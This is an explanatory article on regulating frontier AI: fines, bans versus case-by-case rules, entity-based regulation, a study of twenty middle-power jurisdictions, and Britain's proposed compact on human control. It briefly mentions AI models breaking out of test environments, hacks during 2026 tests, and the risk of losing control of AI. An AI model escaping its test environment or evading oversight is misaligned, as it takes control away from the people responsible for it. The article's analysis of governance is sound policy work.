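A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $300 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is less than that company takes in every hour. Violating SB 53 can still expose a company to embarrassment and lawsuits, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

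The federal government may also try to stop states from enforcing such laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Herbosch notes in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

### What regulators can learn

The best argument for case-by-case regulation is that it forbids less than a ban does. A regulator could let a hospital adapt a leading model to read scans, which the Sanders-Casar pause would forbid, and still block a version that gives detailed advice on making viruses more contagious.

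Regulators can ask whether a particular model helps an untrained person build a weapon or breaks out of its test environment, and require a remedy if it does. They can do this without agreeing on what superintelligence is or determining whether the model exceeds human performance in most domains.

Regulators can also revise their rules as they learn. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the main task of AI regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about how large the dangers are. A successful ban would leave some of that uncertainty, because nobody could study the banned systems. Herbosch thinks narrow requirements, such as good documentation and clear accountability, could make AI much safer without hindering innovation much.

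How much regulators learn depends on whether they can measure the risk. Nuclear engineers break a possible accident down into smaller failures. If a pump and an independent backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, both will fail together about once in 10,000 times. Engineers can do this because they know a reactor's parts and most of the ways each can fail. Jackson and colleagues write that general-purpose AI lacks this advantage because it works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

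### Regulating the company instead of the model

Carnegie's proposed spending trigger comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want regulation to cover large AI developers rather than particular models. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their risky products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that build the most advanced AI.

They also doubt that a statute can define training compute well enough. Their examples include the following:

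- A training run fails halfway and the company restarts it from a saved copy. Does the repeated work count twice?
- A model keeps learning while customers use it. Does all of that use count as training?
- A large, regulated model discovers a better design, and the company uses it to train a small model. Does the law cover the small model too?

A law that covers the whole company avoids most of these questions. It can also deal with dangers outside the models themselves, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or someone stealing a secret training method. And it could apply to tests like the ones that went wrong in the summer of 2026, whether or not the company planned to sell the model.

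Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the companies would have to do, so their proposal could lead to light reporting rules or to strict licensing. Which companies are covered also depends on the trigger. California's SB 53 already bases its duties partly on a company's revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would escape most of them. A test based on spending would cover that start-up.

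### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

Most governments have to regulate models that foreign companies build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules in twenty jurisdictions in that position, including Japan, Kenya and Peru. It counts the EU as one jurisdiction and also examines France and Germany separately.

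The researchers excluded any jurisdiction that was home to a company that had trained a model above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. They chose jurisdictions from different regions, partly based on the languages their team could read. They then scored each one on measures such as economic weight, defence and computing resources to check that the sample covered a wide range. Because the sample was not random, the results may not hold for other countries.

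They found 127 prohibitions related to general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful result. Campaigners for red lines mostly want limits on capabilities, which a developer can test before release. Only 43% of the prohibitions fall within the six areas where the Global Call for AI Red Lines reports growing agreement. Just one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition states the level of model capability at which it applies.

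The gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the study left out defence and national security laws and counted only rules connected to general-purpose AI. Many countries' criminal law already forbids making nerve gas, whether or not the maker uses AI.

The absolute bans were also the least likely to specify how to detect a breach. Of the 39, 27 named no method, a much higher share than among conditional bans. Conditional rules usually belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors, while absolute ones tend to appear in criminal codes and ethics charters. This is some evidence that a ban needs a regulator, as the chemical weapons treaty has. But the researchers recorded only what the texts provide for, and police investigate many crimes without a statute that specifies how.

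Regulation was often weak too. Of 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them, six were in binding law. Only two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. South Korea's compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, so the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in the earlier example would face extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. A model above the South Korean threshold must also meet two further conditions before the duties apply.

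### Approval that comes too late

Supporters of a ban object that regulators usually wait for evidence of harm. Randolph and Rotenberg, who want AI assessments to end in a "go/no go" decision, cite the 1988 US ban on lawn darts, which followed a few deaths. That delay is tolerable for lawn darts, but not for an AI system if, as Hernandez warned, the first conclusive evidence that it is dangerous is a disaster.

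Requiring approval before release doesn't fully resolve this objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. The hacks of 2026 happened during tests, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented them. A regulator could require approval before training, but it would have to predict what a model will be able to do, much as a legislature does when it writes a ban.

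The other objection is that the evidence may come from the companies being regulated. Schwab and colleagues found that 90 of the 136 provisions on testing and verification allow or require organisations to assess themselves, while 30 allow an independent third party to do it. Companies know their own systems best, but they lose money if a test goes badly. That incentive can affect even a company that wrote the rule itself. Karnofsky describes pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models had not reached the next threshold.

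The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself instead of relying on a company's word. A company that gives inaccurate information or refuses access may be fined for that alone, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office has also hired METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to help it assess the risk of losing control of them. These powers are a reasonable answer to the worry about biased evidence if the office has enough staff to use them, but they do less to address the worry about timing.

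Regulating how organisations use AI is also easier than regulating the development of more capable models. A government already inspects banks and hospitals, so it can add questions about the AI they use. When governments regulate development, inspectors have trouble verifying what a developer is doing, governments have reasons to regulate their own companies leniently, and the benefits of better AI make long restraint unpopular. Some critics conclude that governments should try to shape development rather than stop it, make society more resilient, and require whoever leads in AI to be open and accountable.

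Those difficulties weaken the case for strict licensing as well as for bans, though they weaken the case for bans more because people have to give up more under a ban. But resilience helps only if society can recover from whatever goes wrong. People who expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable don't think society could recover.

### Britain's "line in the sand"

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "line in the sand" and asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

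Despite the phrase, Burnham's proposal is a principle rather than a bright line. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software in a day, and an employee approves them all with one click. The employee is still formally in control but probably hasn't understood the changes. An inspector would need a more specific rule to decide whether the company had crossed the line.

Governments have already tried several ways of writing such rules. Guidelines in India require human approval for critical actions, and a framework in the Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a switch that can stop a system immediately. An inspector could check for a switch more easily than for "control". Schwab and colleagues found no threshold shared by these and similar rules in the EU and the United Arab Emirates, so negotiators would have to create one.

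Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but companies choose which ones to submit and the institute can't stop a release. The study found twelve binding British provisions related to general-purpose AI, in laws on online safety and crime, but none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.
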